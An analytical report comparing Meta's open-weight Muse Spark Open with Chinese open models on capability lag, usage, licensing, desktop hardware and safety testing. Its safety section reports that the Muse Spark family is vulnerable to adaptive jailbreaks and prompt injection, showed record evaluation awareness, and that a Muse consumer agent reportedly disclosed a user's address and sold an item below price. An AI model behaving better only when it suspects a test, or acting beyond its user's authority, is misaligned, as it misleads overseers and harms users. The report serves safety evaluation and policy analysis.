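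In cybersecurity, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. It also lists a seven-month lag at reasoning about furniture assembly. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

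| Source | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American | 7 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
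| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

These figures do not establish whether open models are catching up. UK AISI estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months, and that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. A new rule or a different set of tests can change an estimate by more than either of these shifts.

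If GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is slightly better than GLM-5.2, was at most about seven months behind the closed frontier on 15 October. If GLM-5.2 only matched GPT-5.2, as CAISI found, the gap was at most about ten months. CAISI's finding is probably more accurate for difficult software work, because it relies partly on a test that no developer could have prepared for. In either case, American open models were considerably further behind American closed models than behind Chinese open ones.

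### What voters prefer

Arena, the voting site where Llama 4 got its disputed rating, measures which answers people prefer. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese outlet IT之家 (IT Home), gives the ratings for 16–22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1527, and Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model, was 22nd with 1488. On the usual Elo scale, a 39-point gap means voters would still prefer Kimi K3's answer in about 44% of direct comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon.

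The same ratings look much worse for China when converted into months, though. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was still rated 1503 more than nine months later, ahead of every Chinese model. The lag looks this long because the votes behind the ratings barely distinguish old models from new ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was also rated 1503. A lag in months based on these ratings therefore means very little.

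Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1482 in the general ranking, below the older Kimi K3 but within the margin of error. It scores much higher than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index. In the separate ranking for web design and front-end code, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24 points ahead of its predecessor, and Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max was ninth overall. Chinese models are thus closer to the top in some kinds of work than in the general ranking. IT Home lists only the top ten models and the Chinese models below them, so its report does not show where voters ranked Muse Spark Open.

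Percentages can make such gaps look smaller than they are. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had found near parity, with a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 in November was also just under 3% of the leader's rating. But Elo ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut that percentage by two fifths, even though the votes behind the ratings would be the same.

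## Who uses Chinese and American open models

Chinese models lead American ones by more in usage than in test scores, but the size of the usage lead depends heavily on how it is measured. Most of the public data cover requests sent through the OpenRouter marketplace and downloads of model weights from Hugging Face. Neither shows what businesses run on their own machines.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

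OpenRouter lets developers use models from many companies through a single API and switch between them without rewriting their software. It charges a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. Because requests pass through its system, OpenRouter can count the tokens each model handles.

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, 8.2% more than the week before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111.16 trillion tokens between them, while the other three were American and handled 19.21 trillion. DeepSeek held the top two places for the fifth week running. Chinese models led for the thirtieth straight week, a run that began around the start of May.

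The remaining 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, which Yicai does not list. Even if all of those models were American, the American total would be 99 trillion. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of OpenRouter's traffic that week, and American models had between 9% and 47%.

These totals include closed models, but the three most-used models were all Chinese models with published weights. The October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion tokens, the earlier version 15.4 trillion, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash 12.2 trillion. Together, these three processed 44% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Tencent's new Hunyuan Hy4 flash came fourth with 10.2 trillion.

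All four have "flash" in their names, a label that developers usually give to their faster, cheaper models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open model, was not among them. China's lead in traffic therefore comes more from cheap models that are good enough than from its best ones. This fits Aleinikov's argument about cost. It is also a problem for Muse Spark Open, because GLM-5.3 Flash is both stronger and cheaper to run.

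The lead is also recent. A year earlier OpenRouter handled only 7.18 trillion tokens a week, and MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which studied the ten most-used open models in each month, found that positions can change within weeks. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of those models' tokens. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which means no Llama model was still in the top ten.

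Reports of China's share vary widely because some count only open models and others include closed ones. Lambert and Brand put it at 72.7% among the leading open models in January 2026. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* describes a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens that included closed models. In that study, Chinese models averaged 13% of weekly tokens in 2025, and the share of Chinese open models peaked at nearly 30%.

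### What token counts leave out

OpenRouter's figures exclude anyone who buys directly from an AI company or a cloud company, runs a model on their own hardware, or uses a consumer app. For example, they omit a bank with an Anthropic contract and a student in Beijing who uses DeepSeek's app. Developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers.

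Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, preferred Hugging Face downloads to OpenRouter's data, arguing that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users and that its figures favour models with no API elsewhere. The last point does not explain DeepSeek's lead well, since DeepSeek sells its own API.

A wordy model also gets a higher token count for the same work. GLM-5.3 writes about twice as many tokens per task as Muse Spark Open, so it would appear about twice as popular if customers gave both models the same number of tasks.

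Token counts also don't measure revenue. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that token shares understate companies whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more than others. In the November figures, the three American models would earn as much as the six Chinese ones if American tokens cost about 5.8 times as much on average. Yicai does not name the American models, so their prices are unknown. It reports that foreign competitors remain strong in high-value tasks and that Chinese developers struggle to turn traffic into revenue.

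Discounts can inflate traffic too, and American companies also offer them. Meta's standard price for the closed Muse Spark 1.3 is $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists a "contributor" version at $0.10 and $0.20. Mixpeek's *Muse Spark* explains that this is the same model, but in exchange for the lower price, Meta uses the customer's traffic to improve its products. The discounted tokens count the same in traffic figures as those sold at full price.

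### Downloads from Hugging Face

Lambert and Brand also tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads in total, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese total. They had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama models, with 476 million. Without those two families, American models would be slightly ahead, by about 247 million to 208 million. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai get most of the attention in comparisons of the strongest models but contribute little to China's lead in downloads.

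Model size matters just as much. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. Adding up each list by the developer's home region gives these totals, in millions of downloads:

| Parameters | Chinese | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 186 | 100 | 13 |
| 1–5 billion | 681 | 163 | 0 |
| 7–9 billion | 292 | 268 | 90 |
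| 10–50 billion | 136 | 119 | 21 |
| 50–100 billion | 39 | 48 | 0 |
| 100–250 billion | 20 | 38 | 21 |
| Over 250 billion | 95 | 25 | 0 |

Three quarters of China's lead over the United States on these lists comes from models with 1 to 5 billion parameters. These are useful for simple jobs on modest hardware, but they have little to do with the contest between Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3. American models lead between 50 and 250 billion parameters. In the largest class, which includes Muse Spark Open, Chinese models lead by almost four to one. All American downloads in that class are of Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in July 2024.

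Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from software. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests keep downloading a small old model that hardly anyone uses. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one to the count. Hugging Face's count also excludes downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

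Longpre and colleagues tried to remove automated traffic. They counted at most one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. More than half went to models from unaffiliated users and international online communities. Some of these groups repackage other developers' models, so the figures for both countries are probably too low. The study also covers image, speech and video models, which Lambert and Brand mostly leave out.

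The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes very different figures to the same study, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. These cannot come from the study's cleaned data, which counts only 2.2 billion downloads worldwide over five years, because The Decoder's table shows 2.7 billion for China alone. They probably come from the study's public dashboard, which does not remove repeated downloads in the same way. China's lead over the United States is 8% in the cleaned data and 58% in The Decoder's figures.

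AI World reports a Chinese share of over 45% for recent models, but it used the same dashboard as The Decoder, so its figure is not independent confirmation. Hugging Face estimates 41% for the past year. China was probably ahead by the second half of 2025 on any of these methods, but the cleaned data suggest a much smaller lead than the headlines did.

### Models built on other models

A derivative is a model made by adapting an existing one, for instance by training it further on medical texts. Making one takes more effort than downloading the original, so derivatives are better evidence that developers are building on a model. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share peaked at 58%, when Mistral's early models were popular, and had fallen to 4% by then.

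Qwen accounts for nearly all of the Chinese share. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, more than Google and Meta combined, and over 200,000 when including every model tagged Qwen. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. Low prices help start the loop.

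Llama's decline suggests the loop may not be permanent. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026. Developers had started moving to Qwen before Llama 4 disappointed them, partly because Alibaba released good models in many sizes.

Derivative counts also have weaknesses. Lambert and Brand rely on a tag that names the parent model. They leave out models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to another format, but spam still distorted the figures for June 2024. A student's experiment counts as much as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and a company that adapts Qwen privately does not appear in the data.

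### What businesses run

Evidence about businesses is much thinner, mostly reporting and impressions. In May 2025, Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* argued that people vastly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models were Chinese. Some of these companies applied this restriction even to models run on their own machines, where the weights alone cannot send anything back to the developer.

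*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by August 2026 some enterprises were beginning to look beyond American suppliers as Chinese open models improved. Both accounts can be right, since a bank may keep its ban while a start-up switches to GLM, but neither shows how many companies are in each group.

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.2. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified Hugging Face accounts, but an account does not show whether a company uses an open model in a product or which country the model comes from.

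Hugging Face also found that people tend to use models most in the region that produced them, partly because those models suit local languages and needs. This would give American models some advantage with American businesses. It also means worldwide totals are a poor guide to what companies in any one country use.

### Whether Western models win more adoption

Lambert gave no figures in October to support his claim that Western open models win more adoption than Chinese ones of equal performance and size. But his earlier work with Brand includes a measure designed for comparisons of this kind, the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

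RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number of downloads at the same age among leading models in the same size class, b. A score of 5 means a model has five times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model had at that age. This prevents models from scoring high just because they are small or old.

The table gives the scores that Lambert and Brand discuss for recent large models, with a dash where they do not discuss one.

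| Model | Country | Size class | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 100–250 billion | 17.0 | 19.4 | – | 11.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 100–250 billion | 7.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 4.2 | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 5.9 | 6.8 | 20.2 | – | 7.4 |
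| Kimi K2.5 | China | Over 250 billion | 1.6 | – | – | – | 9.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | Over 250 billion | 4.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 | – | 5.9 |

The best comparison is between Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which are almost the same size. Nemotron had nearly four times as many downloads as Qwen after 14 days, but only 1.6 times as many after 60 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b held its lead better and still scored 20.3 after 180 days. Lambert and Brand conclude that American models are relatively popular even long after release, which is a fair reading for Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b.

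However, this is a narrow basis for a general rule. RAM adjusts for a model's size and age but not its performance, so a high score does not show that a model did better than an equally capable rival. OpenAI and Nvidia are also unusual developers, because OpenAI is probably the best-known company in AI and Nvidia makes the chips for which developers optimise most open models. Llama 4 was also Western, but it did not stop Meta's collapse on OpenRouter.

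The evidence is weakest for models as large as Muse Spark Open. Three Chinese models in the largest class did well, but the table has no recent American model to compare them with. Early scores can also be misleading. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period that Lambert and Brand monitored, yet by May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total in its class.

A shortage of good Western models could explain much of the pattern. Among the ten most-downloaded models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b is the only American one, while five are Chinese. Companies that refuse Chinese models have had few good alternatives, so their demand has gone to a handful of Western ones. Each of these can then have more users than its Chinese equivalents, even though Chinese models have more users overall. If this is the main reason, Meta's advantage will shrink as Reflection,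 Mistral and others release competing models.

Equal test scores may also conceal a difference in quality. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* compares models from 2025 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same test. Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their performance on the newer questions, compared with 10% for Western models. If Chinese developers tune their models more closely to known tests, users may prefer a Western model with the same score because it works better. But the evidence is only suggestive. The p-value was 0.09, so a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time even if the two groups did not differ, and the Western average includes a 60% loss by one version of GPT-4o.

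Some of the gap may come from measuring use by downloads. Users in China can get weights from ModelScope, and anyone can use DeepSeek's cheap API without downloading anything. Neither kind of use counts toward a metric based on Hugging Face downloads. On OpenRouter, which measures use through an API, Chinese models dominate.

Lambert is probably right that many customers will choose a Western open model when a reasonable one exists, but his published figures don't show how strong that preference is between models that perform equally well. A better test would match models by score, size and release date, then compare downloads and token use. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a site that combines these measures for 792 models, so Lambert has much of the data he would need.

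### Muse Spark Open since October

Meta gave no price or usage figures when it released Muse Spark Open. Yicai reported that the top four models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November were all Chinese, and that the fourth had 10.2 trillion tokens. Muse Spark Open therefore had at most that many, or under 5% of the total, and possibly far fewer.

The 10.2 million American downloads of "Muse" reported in the news are of a consumer app, so they are not evidence of demand for the open weights. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Meta launched the app on 8 September and devoted an estimated 39% of its advertising spending to it in the first weeks of October.

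Each inference provider sets its own price for Muse Spark Open. Aleinikov's estimate of its cost per task helps compare it with other models, but customers usually pay by the token. The closest reference for its price is Meta's standard price for the closed Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta also charged for version 1.3.

Meta's contributor discount may take customers away from its own open model. Developers willing to share data can use the newer and stronger Muse Spark 1.3 for $0.10 per million input tokens. A company that hosts an 816-billion-parameter model without getting data in return would find that price hard to match. Muse Spark Open is more attractive to customers who need to keep their data private or want to alter the model. Those who run it on their own machines will not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

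Muse Spark Open's downloads will take longer to judge. Users need to get access on Hugging Face before they can download the model, which probably keeps out some automated traffic. Older models also have a large head start. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model from 2026 had reached the site's 25 most-downloaded by August.

RAM would be a fairer test because it compares models at the same age. Muse Spark Open will be 90 days old on 13 January 2027. At that age, Qwen3.5-397B scored 5.9, GLM-5 scored 7.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 9.6. If Meta's model scores clearly higher despite its more restrictive licence, that would be the first good evidence that Lambert's claim holds for the largest models.

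## What the licence, hardware tests and safety documents show

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Meta describes the commercial terms as "limited" and says they let many developers use the model for free. That is a fair summary for a small developer, but a company that grows, resells access or trains other models on Muse's answers faces more conditions than it would with DeepSeek.

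### The Muse Model License

Anyone who builds a product on the model must display "Built with Muse", according to Lambert. Users must also agree to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses Meta forbids. The licence permits internal research and applications, so a company that only uses the model to check its own software has less to worry about than one that sells a product built on it.

Companies above a revenue threshold need a separate agreement with Meta. Riley puts the threshold at $20 million over twelve months for companies that host the model, while Lambert puts it at $20 million a month, counting the revenue of the whole business. A hosting company with revenue of $60 million a year would need Meta's agreement on Riley's account but not on Lambert's. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 used $20 million a month, but Meta may have copied that figure or Lambert may have had it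 in mind, so it doesn't show which account is right. Meta's announcement doesn't give a number, so a company between the two thresholds would need to check the licence file rather than rely on either summary.

Lambert explains that other developers of open models set thresholds like Meta's so that they can negotiate a share of the revenue when someone resells access. If Meta does the same, it could earn money from the inference providers that compete with its paid service, and giving the weights away would cost it less than it first appears.

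The licence's broadest terms cover outputs and derivatives. Suppose a start-up has Muse Spark Open write a million worked examples and trains its own small model on them. On Lambert's reading, the label, use policy and revenue threshold all apply to those examples and to models derived from Muse, and it is legally unclear whether anyone can safely use the model to make training data. No court has tested the licence. Enforcement would also be hard, because there is no reliable way to tell from a page of text which model wrote it.

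Meta allows distillation from Muse Spark Open, but with conditions. Those conditions are somewhat at odds with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended distillation by arguing that people may learn from anything they can observe.

### Which of the models are open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the usual definition of open source, which says a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of work. Muse Spark Open fails both conditions, because its licence treats large companies differently and its use policy rules out some purposes. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, nevertheless calls the model "a top open source choice for safety".

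Muse Glimmer, the laptop-sized model that Meta released in August, has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. The licence requires users to keep the copyright and licence notices and to mark changed files, but it has no revenue threshold or use policy. Artificial Analysis notes that Meta had released all its earlier open models under a Llama licence, so Glimmer's terms are the most permissive Meta has offered. Glimmer is also Meta's weakest current model, and Meta went back to custom terms for the model that could take business from the company.

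| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Product label, use policy, separate agreement above a revenue threshold, terms on outputs and derivatives |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changes |
| DeepSeek models since R1 | MIT | Keep the notice |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | MIT with an added condition | Show the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |

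Moonshot's 2025 terms are thus closer to Meta's than to DeepSeek's. Artificial Analysis gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the same openness score as Glimmer and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A business choosing GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.8 still needs to check that version's terms, because developers change licences between releases, as Meta did within ten weeks.

Releasing only a model's weights, even under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI. The definition also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Glimmer and the DeepSeek models have open-source licences, which is what most businesses care about, but they are more accurately called open-weight models.

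The label has legal consequences in Europe, but the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act stops "exactly where frontier models start", as Constantin points out. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and such a model loses the exemption. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta used more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, so the new model may well be over the threshold. If it is, Meta would not have qualified for the exemption even with a freer licence.

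### Running the model on a desktop

Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studio computers with the M5 Ultra chip. Each computer has up to 512 GB of memory that the graphics processor can use directly.

Whether the model fits depends on how many bits each weight takes up. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, 816 billion weights would need 1,632 GB, and two Mac Studios have 1,024 GB. Compression to 4 bits cuts the size to about a quarter. A typical method also stores two 16-bit correction numbers for every 64 weights, which adds half a bit per weight:

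816 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 459 GB

Two machines hold the compressed weights with 565 GB to spare for the operating system and the working memory, which grows as the model reads longer documents. One machine could hold the weights, but only 53 GB would remain for everything else. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* provides a ready-made 4-bit version, so users don't have to compress the model themselves. Compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the desktop model may score slightly lower than the one on servers.

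The table below shows the same calculation for other open models. The last two columns are based on the fewest 512 GB machines that can hold each model's weights.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 4.5 bits | Machines | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501 billion | 282 GB | 1 | 230 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 424 GB | 1 | 88 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 459 GB | 1 | 53 GB |
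| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,350 GB | 3 | 186 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,575 GB | 4 | 473 GB |

Kimi K3's published weights are already compressed to about 4.5 bits per parameter and take up 1.56 terabytes, which leaves little room for further compression. To fit on two Mac Studios, they would have to shrink to under 3 bits per parameter, where a loss of quality becomes much more likely.

Meta's model is therefore much easier to run at home than Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8, but not easier than GLM-5.3, which was available two months earlier. The claim "first in its class" must depend on Meta and Apple's software work or on a narrow definition of the class, because GLM-5.3 would have qualified earlier on memory requirements alone.

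Memory also limits speed. For every token it writes, the computer has to read the active weights, which come to about 24 GB at 4.5 bits. An M5 Ultra can read 1.2 TB a second, so two in parallel could in theory produce about 100 tokens a second. In short tests, Apple measured 24.99 tokens a second on two machines and 36.73 on four. Four machines were only 47% faster, probably because they must exchange results for every token. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) rightly warns against confusing the four-machine speed with the two-machine claim.

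Twenty-five tokens a second is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent. A job in which the model writes 50,000 tokens would take 33 minutes, compared with about eight at the 102 tokens a second that Aleinikov reported for the hosted model. Short tests also make a desktop look faster than it would be on agentic work, where the model may have to read thousands of files before it writes anything. Reading speed depends on raw computing power, and a desktop is much further behind a data centre in that than in writing speed.

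Running the model on a desktop doesn't save money either. Two Mac Studios generating text nonstop for 24 hours would produce about 2.2 million tokens. Meta charges $4.25 per million output tokens for its closed Muse Spark 1.3, so the same output would cost roughly $9 from Meta. Input charges would raise that figure, and the machines could produce more by serving several requests at once, but neither would make up for the price of the machines. The hardware makes sense for people who cannot send their data to anyone else, or who want a model that no company can change or withdraw.

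The set-up seems to work for them. Meta ran its tests entirely on the machines, using its coding agent, Muse Code. In one test, the model operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, went through footage frame by frame, picked the strongest moments and cropped them for a vertical screen. Meta did not say how long this took.

Glimmer is the more practical choice for ordinary computers. Artificial Analysis puts the weights of its 4-bit version at about 18 GB, small enough to fit on a well-equipped MacBook or a single high-end graphics card.

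Most people will use Muse Spark Open on servers, and Meta tuned it for those too. Meta rewrote some of the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip, and reports that the new versions run between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as the originals. But on AMD's MI350 chip, the whole system sped up by only 3%, because the rewritten kernels handle operations that take up little of the total time.

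### What Meta tested for

Meta tests its models for three catastrophic risks: helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, helping with serious cyberattacks, and escaping human control. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* calls Meta's rules for this the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. By October, Meta had renamed them the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

Meta says Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release and showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It put detailed results in the model card, the page that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so the weights came out before the full report. If such a report reveals a problem in a closed model, the company can fix the model or withdraw it, but Meta cannot recall any copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded.

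Meta also gave the model extra safety training. A company that runs a closed model can add other protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who ban abusive customers. These protections don't come with downloaded weights, so preventing misuse depends more on the model's own refusals. In the model card, as Lambert quotes it, Meta says the training makes the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails", but still recommends adding guardrails suited to each use. Hosting companies can follow this advice, but people who want to misuse the model will ignore it.

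In June, Meta assessed Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of its closed model that reasons more before it answers. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged its "multi-layered mitigations" adequate, citing as an example how reliably the model refused hazardous requests in chemistry and biology. It then released the model inside its own Meta AI service, where it could keep all the layers in place. Four months later, it published the weights of a newer model from the same family, with only one of those layers built in.

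The two decisions may be consistent. Contemplating is a more elaborate system than a single model answering alone, and the additional training may have made Muse Spark Open much harder to misuse. Or Meta may have concluded that the model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere. The full evaluation report should make clear which of these reasons Meta relied on.

It also matters whether Meta tested the model only as released or after a determined attempt to undo its safety training. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous in biology and cybersecurity as the company could make it, then measured the result. This is the better test for open weights because users can train the refusals away. Retraining an 816-billion-parameter model takes far more hardware than two desktop computers, but only one person needs to do it and post the result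 for others to use it.

Another reason to test what retraining can bring out is that, according to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the October Intelligence Index at its highest setting, against 39 for the open model. If they do share a base, most of that nine-point difference comes from post-training, and the published weights could be trained into a considerably stronger model. Meta has also added support for the model to TorchTitan, its software for large-scale training. Few outsiders have the data or computing power to match Meta's post-training, but an assessment of the model as it stood on 15 October would miss any improvements they make.

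Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the first closed model in the family, found low rates of deception and little tendency to cheat on tasks. The model also helped with cyber misuse less often than its peers did. But it was vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps rewording a request until the model complies, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Meta can patch its own service when someone finds a new attack, but a downloaded copy stays vulnerable until its owner updates it.

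Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, also found that Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested. This trait is called evaluation awareness, and Muse Spark showed it at the highest rate Apollo had observed. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will get inflated safety scores, so the finding somewhat weakens the reassuring results. The open model may not share the trait, but it comes from the same family, so the full report should address it.

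Meta's framework doesn't cover the everyday harms a home user is most likely to face. AiSeek describes an early complaint about Meta's consumer agent, also called Muse. The agent reportedly gave a buyer its user's street address and sold a keyboard listed at CA$15 for CA$10. Meta's David Singleton promised to investigate and later said the agent had correctly asked for permission in similar situations. The agent is a different product from Muse Spark Open, but anyone who connects the open model to their email and bank account takes on the same kind of risk, without Meta staff to investigate if something goes wrong.

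### Safety evidence on the Chinese models

The most direct comparison is old. besthub.dev's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark* gives refusal rates from Meta's tests in April on dangerous topics such as biological and chemical weapons:

| Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% |
| Muse Spark | 98.0% |

Kimi K2.5 complied with nearly 80% of the requests and Muse Spark with 2%. Even if Meta chose questions that favoured its own model, that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the figures are for the closed Muse Spark and for a Kimi model that Moonshot has since replaced twice. They are also a poor measure of what a model knows. GPT-5.4 refused only 75% of the requests, but OpenAI can block many of the rest with filters outside the model. Moonshot cannot do this when its weights run on someone else's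 machine.

Chinese developers have since become more careful, at least about cybersecurity. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, and Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Delaying a release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the model less capable. Removing training data can make it less capable, and this is harder to reverse than a refusal because anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it to the model.

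There is better outside evidence about Kimi K3's cyber ability than Meta has offered for Muse Spark Open. The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and published how much of a simulated attack it completed, while Meta's assurances about Muse Spark Open rest on its own tests. An outside test would be particularly useful because Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai measure safety differently, so their own results cannot show whose model is the most dangerous to publish.

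### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot take back weights once people have copied them. Meta requires users to get access on Hugging Face before they download Muse Spark Open, as Mixpeek notes, but Unsloth already hosts a converted copy, and no one can recall private copies. If someone later discovers that the model can help make a pathogen, Meta will be able to do little more than warn people.

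That is a reason to wait before publishing, because tests improve with time and developers learn more about how people misuse models. But a model loses value quickly, so competition pushes developers to publish sooner. A developer that spends ten weeks on safety work while a rival such as Moonshot publishes within two will feel pressure to shorten that work.

The events of October are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Meta released its weights before Reflection and Mistral did, when it had not yet published its full evaluation report. But the release came ten weeks after the closed version launched, so Meta is unlikely to have rushed the whole process, and it may have finished the model before the documentation.

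Meta could argue that releasing Muse Spark Open added almost no danger, because stronger Chinese models were already available to download and at least one of the older ones refused far less often. An attacker would therefore have little reason to choose Meta's model. This is a good defence of a model that ranks eighth, provided it is no better than the others at anything dangerous. The Intelligence Index does not measure skill at making weapons, so it cannot be used to check that condition.

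The defence gets weaker if every developer uses it. When each one compares its model only with the best one already published, every release looks like a small step, and no one is responsible for the combined effect. The developer of the leading model also cannot use the defence, so Moonshot could not have used it for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Meta could not use it if Wang achieved his aim of putting American open models ahead.

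Meta also makes a more positive case, arguing with good reason that open release is "part of how safety work advances across the field". An outside researcher with only API access sees just the model's answers, and the company can change the model halfway through an experiment. With the weights, the researcher can repeat a test on exactly the same model, examine the numbers inside it as it runs, and measure how much retraining it takes to remove its refusals. Apollo's finding shows why this access is valuable. To learn whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, researchers would like to find the internal signal for "this is a test", switch it off and see what changes. They can do that with Muse Spark Open but not with Muse Wonder.

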